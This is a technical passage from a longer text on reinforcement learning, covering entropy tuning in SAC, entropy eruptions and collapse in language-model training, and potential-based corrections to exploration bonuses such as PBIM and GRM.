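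The temperature α acts as the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, meaning the price of falling short of the target. After each policy update, the agent adjusts it by

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \lambda\,(H - \bar H)$$

where $H$ is the policy's current average entropy and λ is a learning rate. The temperature rises when entropy is too low and falls when it is too high. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, programs often adjust log α to keep the temperature positive and set the target to minus the number of action dimensions. For a robot with eight motors, each with a control range from −1 to 1, the target is −8, or −1 per motor. A motor has this entropy if the policy chooses uniformly from about 18 per cent of its range.

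*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) points out that the rule in effect holds entropy at the target, even though the constraint is written as a minimum. The rule is still used, for example in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), which applies it to an estimated lower bound on entropy because the exact value is too hard to compute.

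The rule, a form of integral control, can overshoot because the temperature reflects the sum of all past errors. If entropy starts too low, the temperature keeps rising until entropy reaches the target. The temperature is therefore highest just when it should stop pushing entropy up, so entropy continues past the target and the temperature has to come down again.

A simple model shows how the delay matters. Let $e$ be the gap between entropy and its target, and $x$ the gap between the temperature and the value that would hold entropy there. Suppose each unit of temperature eventually changes entropy by $k$, and the policy responds at rate $c$:

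$$\frac{de}{dt} = c\,(kx - e), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -\lambda e$$

The system oscillates if $4\lambda k > c$, meaning the temperature adapts too quickly for the policy to keep up. The swings die out in this model, but they could last longer in a real SAC agent because a new temperature affects the policy partly through the critic. The critic learns from a slowly updated copy of itself, so it takes time to reflect the change.

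No one appears to have published measurements of how often SAC's temperature oscillates. Haarnoja and colleagues found that automatic tuning performed well on all their simulated benchmark tasks, so any swings there probably did little harm.

The best evidence comes from a related controller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots with PPO and used the same kind of multiplier to penalise them for touching hazards. In most environments, the number of violations overshot its limit or oscillated. The penalty and the violations were a quarter of a cycle out of step, as expected from a badly tuned integral controller.

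Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings smaller and shorter, but at the highest rates the penalty jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a term proportional to the current violation worked better, because the penalty could then fall as soon as the violations did. The added term damped the swings over a wide range of settings while keeping returns high. The same change might steady SAC's temperature, though entropy may respond differently from safety violations.

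### Entropy eruptions in language-model agents

Entropy can also rise and fall repeatedly when the agent has no exploration bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports this in language models that act over several steps. The main tasks were AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The experiments used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. They also tested GIGPO, a variant designed for agents.

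In the two main tasks, a successful attempt earned 10 and a failed one 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. The training objective included no bonus for entropy or novelty. Li and colleagues divide the cycle into three phases:

1. **Descent.** The model learns the required format for its actions. The share of valid actions rises quickly, and entropy falls as the model concentrates on a narrower set of attempts.
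2. **Eruption.** Correct and incorrect attempts now look so similar to the model that penalising the incorrect ones also makes the correct ones less likely. The model spreads its probability over other outputs, and entropy rises sharply.
3. **Subsidence.** The model's attempts become more varied, so they interfere less with each other. Correct attempts become more likely again and entropy falls, until the attempts are similar enough for another eruption.

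By contrast, when language models train on single-turn problems such as mathematics, entropy usually falls early and stays low.

The argument for the second phase starts from the update itself. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $i$, and $A_j$ the advantage of attempt $j$. A small update changes the log-probability of attempt $i$ in proportion to

$$\sum_j A_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

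The inner product $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$ of two attempts' gradients measures how much a change aimed at one attempt also affects the other. Suppose a group contains a correct attempt with advantage 1 and an incorrect one with advantage −1. Their gradients point in the same direction, with length 1 for the correct attempt and length 2 for the incorrect one. The correct attempt gains 1 from its own advantage but loses 2 from the penalty on the other attempt, so it becomes less likely overall.

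Li and colleagues show that part of this inner product depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two attempts are. Similar representations make strong interference possible but don't guarantee harm, because the effect also depends on the words in each attempt and on the rest of the network. Correct and incorrect attempts overlapped heavily in all three of the study's agent tasks.

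The last step links falling probabilities to rising entropy. For the model's distribution over complete attempts $y$,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\log\pi(y),\ \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)\Big)$$

Entropy rises when likely attempts tend to lose probability and unlikely ones gain it. After the first phase, valid attempts are among the most likely, so entropy rises when they lose probability.

The measurements fit this account. The log-probability of valid attempts fell during training, most sharply on WebShop. Just before an eruption in one WebShop run, attempts with negative advantages interfered more strongly with the rest of their group than attempts with positive advantages did. Just afterwards, this pattern had largely disappeared. However, this comparison covers only one eruption, so it cannot rule out a common cause of the interference and the eruption.

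In AlfWorld runs with two small models, entropy stayed fairly steady at first and rose after the reward had levelled off. The rise was sharper on WebShop, where the smallest Llama model's reward fell to zero after a sudden jump in entropy. An entropy bonus would probably make matters worse at that point, since it would push entropy even higher.

### Damage that outlasts the eruption

During eruptions, the models repeated more sentences and more often chose product features that did not appear on the shopping page. Some of these attempts still succeeded, so training rewarded the repetition along with the correct answer. These faults often persisted after entropy fell, and sometimes became more common, so the success rate can recover even if the quality of the text does not.

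Li and colleagues tried to prevent eruptions with a method called SEAL. It adds a small classifier that predicts, from the model's internal representation of each token, whether the attempt was correct. Training the two together encourages the model to represent correct and incorrect attempts differently, which should reduce the interference. The classifier is not needed after training.

The table gives success rates in per cent for GRPO without and with SEAL.

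| Model | AlfWorld | AlfWorld with SEAL | WebShop | WebShop with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 82.6 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 87.2 | 94.4 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.1 | 95.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 81.0 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 |

SEAL also raised every average success rate with GIGPO, made entropy smoother and reduced repeated sentences. But some of its gains were within the variation between runs. Over three runs with GRPO, SEAL raised the 7B Qwen model's average from 82.2 to 83.4 per cent on AlfWorld and from 77.0 to 77.7 per cent on WebShop. The 3B Llama model's gain on WebShop, from 67.1 to 77.0 per cent, was much larger than that variation.

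These results make the interference explanation more plausible, since a method designed to reduce interference also reduced the eruptions. But learning to predict success might help an agent for other reasons. Training the classifier on shuffled labels would be one way to check.

### Switching on purpose

Designers can also build an agent to alternate between exploring and exploiting. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) studied when such an agent should switch modes. In explore mode, the agent either acted at random or pursued an RND bonus. In exploit mode, it took the action with the highest estimated task value. They scored the agent in separate episodes without exploration to see whether exploring had improved the policy.

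Most earlier methods explored either one step at a time, for whole episodes, or throughout training. Pîslar and colleagues focused on exploratory periods lasting several steps within an episode. Some of their agents switched between exploring and exploiting after a fixed number of steps or at random. Others switched when their value estimates had recently been wrong. For example, five steps ago an agent might have expected a return of 10, but it has since collected 2 and now expects only 5 more. Ignoring discounting, the total is 3 below its earlier estimate, which suggests that the agent's estimates are poor in this part of the game.

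The size of such errors varies between games and during training, so a fixed threshold would not work everywhere. The agent adjusted the threshold so that it switched at a chosen average rate. In some versions, a separate learning algorithm also chose that rate and the length of the exploration periods by trying several settings and favouring those with higher returns.

Pîslar and colleagues compared these methods on seven Atari games, with three runs per game. Overall, exploring for periods within an episode worked better than taking 1 per cent of actions at random or choosing one mode per episode. Most high-scoring agents spent far less than half their time exploring, but the total amount of exploration did not predict the score well, so timing mattered too.

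The best timing depended on the game:

- In Frostbite, switching at random worked better than switching after a fixed number of steps. One possible reason is that some episodes then contained very little exploration, in a game where a random action can easily be fatal.
- In one comparison with equal amounts of exploration, agents that switched in response to value errors beat blind ones in Frostbite and Gravitar. Among the more adaptive versions, this kind of switching had a clear advantage only in Frostbite.
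- Starting each episode in explore mode consistently helped in some games and hurt in others. Early exploration may matter most when the first few actions determine what the agent can reach later.

With only three runs per game and many versions to choose from, the overall benefit of switching within episodes is better established than any particular trigger. (EIPO, another method that alternates between two policies, uses the alternation to adjust the weight on its bonus.)

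### Telling a harmless swing from a harmful one

The most useful check is to measure the true return with exploration turned off at the same point in each cycle, such as when entropy is lowest. Unless the scores fall from one cycle to the next, the swing is probably not damaging what the agent has learned. For language models, the designer also needs to read samples or measure repetition, because degenerate text can still earn full reward.

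Even a swing that is harmless in this sense can lose a lot of task reward during training. An agent that spends 40 per cent of its time in room B may have learned that A is better, but it still loses 40 per cent of its task reward. The loss matters a great deal if the agent controls real equipment, but little in a simulator.

With a novelty bonus, lengthening intervals between an agent's return visits suggest that the bonus is running out as intended, while steady intervals suggest that something is renewing it. An agent that reaches new places on each cycle may be exploring well, but one that keeps moving between the same two rooms and leaves a door unopened is stuck.

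To find the cause, the designer can copy a saved agent several times and change one thing in each copy. If holding the temperature constant stops the swing, the controller was probably the cause. If fixing each state's bonus at its current value stops it, the changing bonus was probably the cause. If the swing continues after the designer removes every exploration term, interference between updates becomes a more likely explanation.

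## Entropy bonuses in the training of language models

When language models train on single-turn problems such as mathematics, their entropy usually falls early and stays low. Researchers call this "entropy collapse". The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, but the size of a fixed bonus is hard to choose for a language model, and some researchers doubt that total entropy is the right quantity to preserve.

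For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. The task reward is usually 1 if a program accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. Within each group of answers to a question, GRPO gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage, based on the group's rewards $r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

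If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, as when the model gives the same answer eight times, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Entropy can fall very fast during training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its average entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

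### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues (2025) explained the fall in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. A training update changes the model's score for each possible next token $v$ by some amount $\Delta z(v)$. For small updates, entropy follows the same covariance rule as in the eruptions of multi-step agents, applied here to single tokens:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

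Entropy falls when the update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the first token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.022, and raising the second's by 0.1 increases it by the same amount. Penalising an unlikely token also lowers entropy, because its probability moves to the likely ones.

The answers that earn reward are mostly ones the model already favours. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that a 4-billion-parameter model was consistently more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This would explain why entropy falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group average zero. Rewarding a confident right answer lowers entropy more than penalising a less confident wrong answer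 raises it.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked the covariance formula on pairs of successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7 per cent. Since the formula is a mathematical approximation, this result mostly confirms that the changes between checkpoints were small enough for the approximation to hold. It doesn't show whether the lost entropy was useful.

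Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating a model's score $R$ on test problems to its entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. According to this curve, the model gains reward as its entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b - a$ at zero entropy. At an entropy of 0.07, it has only about $0.07a$ left to gain. But the curve describes runs in which nothing kept entropy from falling, so it does not predict what would happen if an intervention kept entropy up. Li and colleagues argue that reward and entropy need not trade off in this way.

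### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

A language model may choose among 150,000 tokens at every step, so an entropy bonus strongly rewards spreading probability over useless ones. Suppose the right token earns a reward 1 higher than each of the others. The Boltzmann policy maximizes reward plus current entropy. With a bonus weight of 0.1, it picks the right token only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 99.97 per cent at a weight of 0.05. If the right token's reward is only 0.1 higher, the probability is 13 per cent even at a weight of 0.01. A single weight therefore cannot suit every token in an answer.

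The risk of error also accumulates over a long answer. If the model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of choosing a token that ruins the answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its 500-token answers will avoid one.

Training rarely reaches the policy that these calculations describe, because tokens with tiny probabilities gain probability slowly. This is probably why some bonuses that look too large in the calculations do little damage in short runs.

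An entropy bonus whose weight is modest at the start of training can also become dominant later. As the model improves, more groups of sampled responses are entirely correct, and these groups have zero advantages. The entropy bonus still applies to them, with no reward signal to oppose it.

### Five versions of a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a series of attempts to stop entropy collapse in a 4-billion-parameter model. The model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

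The first version had no entropy control. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, its attempts at each question became more alike, and learning stalled. The problem was easy to miss because the run did not crash.

The second version added an entropy bonus that was too large. Entropy exploded and the model produced incoherent text. The third version used a smaller bonus and also failed, although Verma's accounts of how differ. In one, the collapse returned. In another, entropy still exploded, but more slowly and after a temporary peak in accuracy.

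The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which relaxes PPO's limit on raising a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, PPO's objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one round of updates. Clip-Higher typically raises this limit to 28 per cent and leaves the limit on decreases at 20 per cent, so the probabilities of rare tokens that lead to right answers can grow faster. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

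The fifth version added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues. It excludes from the update some of the tokens whose probability and advantage are both unusually high, since these contribute most to the fall in entropy. Verma excluded only about 2 tokens in 10,000. Entropy oscillated by decreasing amounts, reached about 0.73 and then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750, without collapsing or exploding.

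The fifth run was the most successful of the five, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Clip-Cov because it also kept Clip-Higher and used a reward that gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. Entropy also stayed up in a related run without Clip-Cov, although accuracy fluctuated, so the other changes may explain part of the stability.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. The fifth version scored 66.7 per cent when Verma tested it on about 36 questions from a trivia set, but 55.6 and 44.0 per cent in two later tests with 500 questions. It was still the best of the five versions, though the size of its lead is unclear.

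Verma later trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. Without entropy control, the model's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens. Clip-Cov and a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this collapse. But the sixth version of the agent did not learn to solve the task, even though its entropy remained stable for 146 steps.

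### Whether a stable setting exists

Verma concludes that "a global entropy bonus has no stable setting" because the bonus exerts a constant force while the pressure towards collapse changes. A weight that works at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Even with a fixed weight, the pull of an entropy bonus depends on the policy. With two tokens, the bonus pulls harder against the reward as the odds become more uneven, and the two balance when the log-odds equal the difference in value divided by the weight. This balance is stable if that difference stays constant. A fixed weight fails only if conditions change enough during training, and the failure of two settings does not show that every setting between them would fail.

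In other experiments, small entropy bonuses had little effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues added one to GRPO, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems fell from 47.2 to 47.0 per cent. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens, it rose from 47.4 to 47.5 per cent. Verma's own table of recommended settings includes an entropy bonus of 0.0001 for a different kind of training, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

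Xu and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.01, and average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 45.5 to 47.8 per cent. But after about 400 steps, entropy grew uncontrollably and answers became much longer. They had saved a checkpoint every ten steps and reported the one with the best average accuracy, so the gain may come from a checkpoint saved before this happened. Training for a fixed number of steps might have produced a much worse model.

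The bonus also failed to produce useful variety, although it made the model more random. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, called pass@32, fell from 59.8 to 50.1 per cent. Variety should raise this measure, since the model needs only one correct answer.

Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than Verma's. A fixed bonus can be harmless or help for a while, but a weight that works early in training may stop working later. None of these runs shows a large lasting benefit.

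### Steering entropy without paying for it

Entrocraft, the method that Li and colleagues propose, controls entropy by choosing which answers the model learns from. The designer sets a target range for each stage of training. The method then works as follows:

1. If entropy is within the range, the model trains on all its answers as usual.
2. If entropy is too low, the method discards answers with positive advantages, so the model learns only from its mistakes. Making a fairly likely wrong answer less likely tends to raise entropy.
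3. If entropy is too high, the method discards answers with negative advantages, so the model learns only from its successes.

The reward does not include a bonus for randomness, so the model cannot exploit one. Discarding answers still biases the updates, because the remaining answers are no longer a representative sample of the model's output.

Entrocraft raised average accuracy with GRPO from 47.2 to 53.5 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for Clip-Cov. With GSPO, it raised accuracy less, from 47.4 to 49.8 per cent. In longer runs, ordinary GRPO's score on AIME 2025 problems fell from 9.9 per cent after 100,000 training samples to 9.4 per cent after 400,000, while Entrocraft's rose from 13.1 to 16.2 per cent.

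Li and colleagues' best schedule started with a target entropy range of 0.6 to 0.7 and lowered it steadily to between 0.1 and 0.2. Training with a constant target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then the model made few mistakes, so each attempt to raise entropy relied on a handful of wrong answers. The same shortage of wrong answers would affect any method that raises entropy by learning from failures.

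Clip-Cov also became unstable in the longer runs. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, it scored 79.7 per cent after 300,000 samples, slightly ahead of Entrocraft's 79.3 per cent. Its entropy then exploded, and its score fell to 77.5 per cent by 400,000 samples. Clip-Cov is therefore not stable in general, although it stabilised Verma's search agent for 750 steps.

Xu and colleagues take a different approach, on-policy entropy flow optimisation, which keeps every answer but reweights its tokens. For each token, the method estimates whether the update will raise or lower entropy. It multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$, where

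$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

Here $U$ is the total expected increase in entropy from the batch and $D$ is the total expected decrease. If $U$ is 1 and $D$ is 3, then $\lambda$ is 0.5, which raises the increases to 1.5 and reduces the decreases to 1.5, so the expected net change in entropy is zero. The balance is only approximate because the estimate assumes that the model can adjust each token's score independently, which is not true of a neural network.

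With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 52.4 per cent, compared with 45.5 for ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement came from making one larger update per batch of answers, with a higher learning rate, which raised accuracy to 50.1 per cent even though entropy still collapsed. Ordinary GRPO made eight updates per batch, so the later ones used slightly outdated data. Reweighting the tokens added the last 2.3 points. A second model gave a similar result, with 44.8 per cent for GRPO, 50.1 for the single update and 51.9 for the full method.

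Adapting $\lambda$ to each batch seems to matter. Xu and colleagues tried a constant $\lambda$ of 0.001, the average value during training, and got 49.8 per cent. They describe this as an improvement over ordinary GRPO, which scored 45.5 per cent, but it is no better than the 50.1 per cent from a single update per batch. Any benefit must therefore come from larger corrections in particular batches.

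### Which entropy is worth keeping

These methods all treat total entropy as the quantity to control. Yu and colleagues object that total entropy mixes useful variety with useless variety. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, the entropy of its complete answers is exactly

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first term measures uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. The other two measure the variety among right answers and among wrong answers.

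For example, suppose a model is right half the time and has 4 equally likely right answers and 64 equally likely wrong ones. (The right answers are different solutions that reach the same result.) Its entropy is 3.47. Training could change it in two ways:

| Model | Chance of a right answer | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 4 | 64 | 3.47 |
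| Learns to avoid mistakes | 90% | 4 | 64 | 1.99 |
| Loses variety | 50% | 1 | 13 | 1.98 |

The last two models have almost the same entropy, but one has learned a great deal and the other has only become repetitive. An entropy bonus would not distinguish between them and would push both back towards randomness.

Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods. They used a language model to group correct solutions by strategy, then calculated the effective number of strategies, which is 4 if a trained model uses four strategies equally often and close to 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. The table shows some results for the smaller model, in per cent. KL-Cov penalises large changes to the tokens that Clip-Cov would leave out, and GTPO is a variant of GRPO that drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training.

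| Method | Average accuracy | At least one of 64 answers right | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 92.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |

Clip-Cov was the most accurate and had some of the lowest entropy. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was less accurate. GTPO was about as accurate as GRPO despite GTPO's near-zero entropy, but it kept the fewest strategies and was the least likely to find a right answer in 64 attempts. Losing variety therefore hurt performance over repeated attempts, which could not be seen from accuracy on single answers.

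The methods ranked differently with the larger model. KL-Cov had the best average accuracy, at 35.7 per cent. Late in training, Clip-Cov's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent in 400 steps, as the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so the groups of answers gave the model almost no signal to recover from.

These results are good evidence that total entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. They are weaker evidence about which method is best, because Yu and colleagues trained each model only once and some test sets were small. One extra correct answer on a 30-question set raises the five-test average by 0.7 points.

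Protecting variety among correct solutions is also promising but unproven. Methods that kept more strategies tended to do better with 64 attempts, but this comparison covers only six methods for the smaller model and five for the larger, and no run directly rewarded variety among correct solutions. Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones for every model they compared, so a bonus on total entropy may largely preserve uncertainty in failed attempts.

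### A novelty bonus for a retrieval agent

An alternative to rewarding randomness is to reward unfamiliar behaviour. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The task reward was 1 for a correct answer. In one run, the model also received 0.1 if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved.

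The test used 100 questions that required two searches, where the second depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77, the model trained on the task reward alone solved 81, and the model trained with the novelty bonus solved 78.

This doesn't show that the bonus did harm, because a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The run without a bonus also solved only 78 questions at step 850 and 81 at the end. Zhai and colleagues treat the comparison as indicative only.

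The bonus may have had little to add. Even before training, the model produced about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, and ordinary training raised this to about 45. The model's main weakness was using what it found, which a reward for finding different paragraphs does not directly address.

The way GRPO calculates advantages can also give a small bonus as much effect as the reward for a correct answer. Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail, but two of them earn the novelty bonus of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those two an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if only those two had been correct. A weight of 0.01 would give the same result. Lowering the weight therefore does not weaken the bonus on questions that the model always gets wrong, unless the designer changes how the advantages are scaled.

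## Rewriting a bonus so that it cannot change the best policy

Lowering a bonus's weight reduces its influence, but even a small bonus can make the wrong policy best. Another option is to rewrite the bonus so that no policy gains from it in the end. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change the best policy, but exploration bonuses generally lack this guarantee. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to provide it for almost any such bonus.

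### Taking the bonus back at the end

With their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the agent collects its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode. It then loses everything it has collected, plus interest to make up for discounting. If $F_t$ is the original bonus at step $t$ and the episode has $N$ steps, the rewritten bonus is

$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{before the last step} \\ -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{-(N-1-n)}\,F_n & \text{at the last step} \end{cases}$$

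For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 before the last step of a four-step episode. Their discounted sum at the start is 1.72. The penalty on the last step is 2.36, which is also 1.72 after three steps of discounting, so it cancels the bonuses.

The method works because any series of bonuses can be written as differences of potentials. Let $U_t$ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step $t$ to the end. Then $F_t = U_t - \gamma U_{t+1}$, which is the shaping formula with $\Phi_t = -U_t$. The original bonus can change the best policy only because the starting potential, $-U_0$, depends on the agent's later actions. PBIM changes the terminal potential from 0 to $-U_0/\gamma^N$, which cancels the starting potential's effect on the return. The programmer doesn't need to know $U_0$ in advance, since the final penalty uses only bonuses the agent has already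 received.

Partway through an episode, the discounted sum of the rewritten bonuses still to come always equals minus the scaled sum of the agent's past bonuses. The scaling divides each past bonus by the discount factor once for every step since the agent received it. The agent's next action cannot change this sum, so the rewritten bonus gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. This requires that the episode ends and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Counts, ICM and RND meet the second condition, but most empowerment bonuses do not.

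Most exploration bonuses are positive, so the agent receives many small gains and then one large loss at the end of the episode. It may learn that the ends of episodes are bad, although the goal is often there. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus before calculating the final penalty.

### What a late correction costs

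The penalty needed to cancel an earlier bonus grows exponentially with the delay between them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 received at the first step requires a penalty of $1/0.99^{1000}$, or about 23,000, if the penalty comes 1,000 steps later.

| Steps until repayment | Penalty at γ = 0.99 | Penalty at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
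| 100 | 2.73 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.72 |
| 4,500 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 90 |

Discounted to the first step, each of these penalties is worth exactly −1. But the critic also has to predict returns for states near the end, where the penalty has hardly been discounted. Critics usually learn by reducing their squared error. An error of 1 per cent on a penalty of 23,000 is 230, which adds about 53,000 to the squared error, while leaving out a task reward of 1 adds only 1. The penalty therefore dominates the critic's training, and the critic's errors distort the policy updates. Scaling all the rewards down does not help, because it shrinks the task reward by the same factor.

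Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, encountered this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes could last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99. They observed penalties of around 10¹⁹. The agent almost immediately learned to stand still with probability close to 1, and it never scored a point. They ran each version of PBIM only once, but penalties this large make a different result unlikely.

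### Choosing when to take it back

The obvious remedy is to recover each bonus sooner. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose the timing:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i$$

The matching function $m_{t,i}$ is the share of step $i$'s bonus that the agent repays at step $t$. It has to meet two conditions:

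- The agent repays every bonus in full by the end of the episode, so $\sum_{t=i}^{N-1} m_{t,i} = 1$ for each $i$.
- The agent never repays a bonus before receiving it, so $m_{t,i} = 0$ whenever $t < i$.

The bonus still must not depend on later actions. Subtracting each bonus in the same step it is given cancels it completely, while subtracting all of them at the last step makes GRM equivalent to PBIM. Forbes and colleagues mostly tested a fixed delay of $D$ steps, with any remaining bonuses subtracted at the end. They also proved that GRM can reproduce every potential-based term that meets their condition for preserving the best policy.

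With a delay of one step, the agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses that bonus when it leaves. If the bonus is the RND error, the result is the potential-based version of NovelD's bonus.

A short delay keeps the penalties small, but the agent also learns sooner that the bonus is worthless. Forbes and colleagues compared delays in DoorKey-8x8, using PPO agents with memory and a bonus of $1/n$ for the $n$th visit to a position within an episode. The table shows results at γ = 0.995 for two bonus weights. Episodes lasted at most 640 steps, so averages near 635 mean the agent almost never reached the goal.

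| Bonus | Average steps per episode, weight 0.02 | Average steps per episode, weight 0.025 | Training steps to converge, weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 635 | 635 | never |
| Uncorrected | 60.5 | 62.0 | 6.1 million |
| PBIM | 636 | 635 | never |
| PBIM, normalised | 51.8 | 51.2 | 1.3 million |
| GRM, delay 10 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 1.2 million |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 37.1 | 38.0 | 1.2 million |
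| GRM, delay 1 | 635 | 35.7 | 5.9 million |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.3 | 37.5 | 1.7 million |

The uncorrected agent was slow because the bonus rewarded waiting. When the agent is one move from the goal, waiting a step lowers the discounted goal reward by 1 − γ = 0.005 and adds a bonus of 0.025/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps the agent has already spent on that square. Waiting therefore increases the total return, including the bonus, if n is less than 4. In a third setting, with γ = 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.005, waiting never increases this total, and the uncorrected agent needed only 37.3 steps.

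A delay of 10 was the most reliable choice. Normalised PBIM converged quickly but took about 14 more steps than GRM with that delay, so preserving the best policy did not ensure that the agent found it. The significance tests compared episodes from the end of training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The unnormalised agent with a delay of 1 failed at one weight and had the shortest episodes at the other, which suggests that the variation could be large.

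Forbes and colleagues also tested Q-learning with an RND bonus on a small grid, where the agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 moves away. They set RND to learn very slowly so the bonus wouldn't fade by itself. The agent without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, while the one with uncorrected RND needed about 4,000 to reach similar rewards. At the end of training, only the agents with no bonus or a delay of 1 took the best route in all ten runs.

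A likely reason is that Q-learning stored one value per square, while the bonus that PBIM has yet to subtract depends on the agent's whole route. In the five-cell maze, this amount is larger for an agent returning to B from the dead end X than for one arriving from A. A table with a single value for B averages the difference over all visits, so the detour can still look worthwhile. With a delay of 1, the amount depends only on the current square, so the table can represent it. The proofs avoid this problem by letting action values depend on the episode's full history.

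The cliff experiments show that a correction can limit the harm from an unnecessary bonus, but not that a corrected bonus helps. Even on a grid 50 squares long, the agent without a bonus was among the best.

### Correcting each step from the agent's own estimates

PBIM and GRM make the total bonus the same whatever the agent does. That is stricter than necessary, because a bonus can favour some actions over others without changing which action is best. For example, adding a second copy of the task reward never changes the best policy, but GRM cannot produce this bonus because its total depends on the agent's actions.

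Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), the method that Forbes and colleagues proposed after PBIM's failure, allows such differences. The agent has separate critics for task rewards and bonuses. Let $Q_E$ be the task value of an action, $V_E$ the policy's average task value in the current state, and $V_I$ the value of its future bonuses. The method first works out how far the action's total value falls short of the policy's average:

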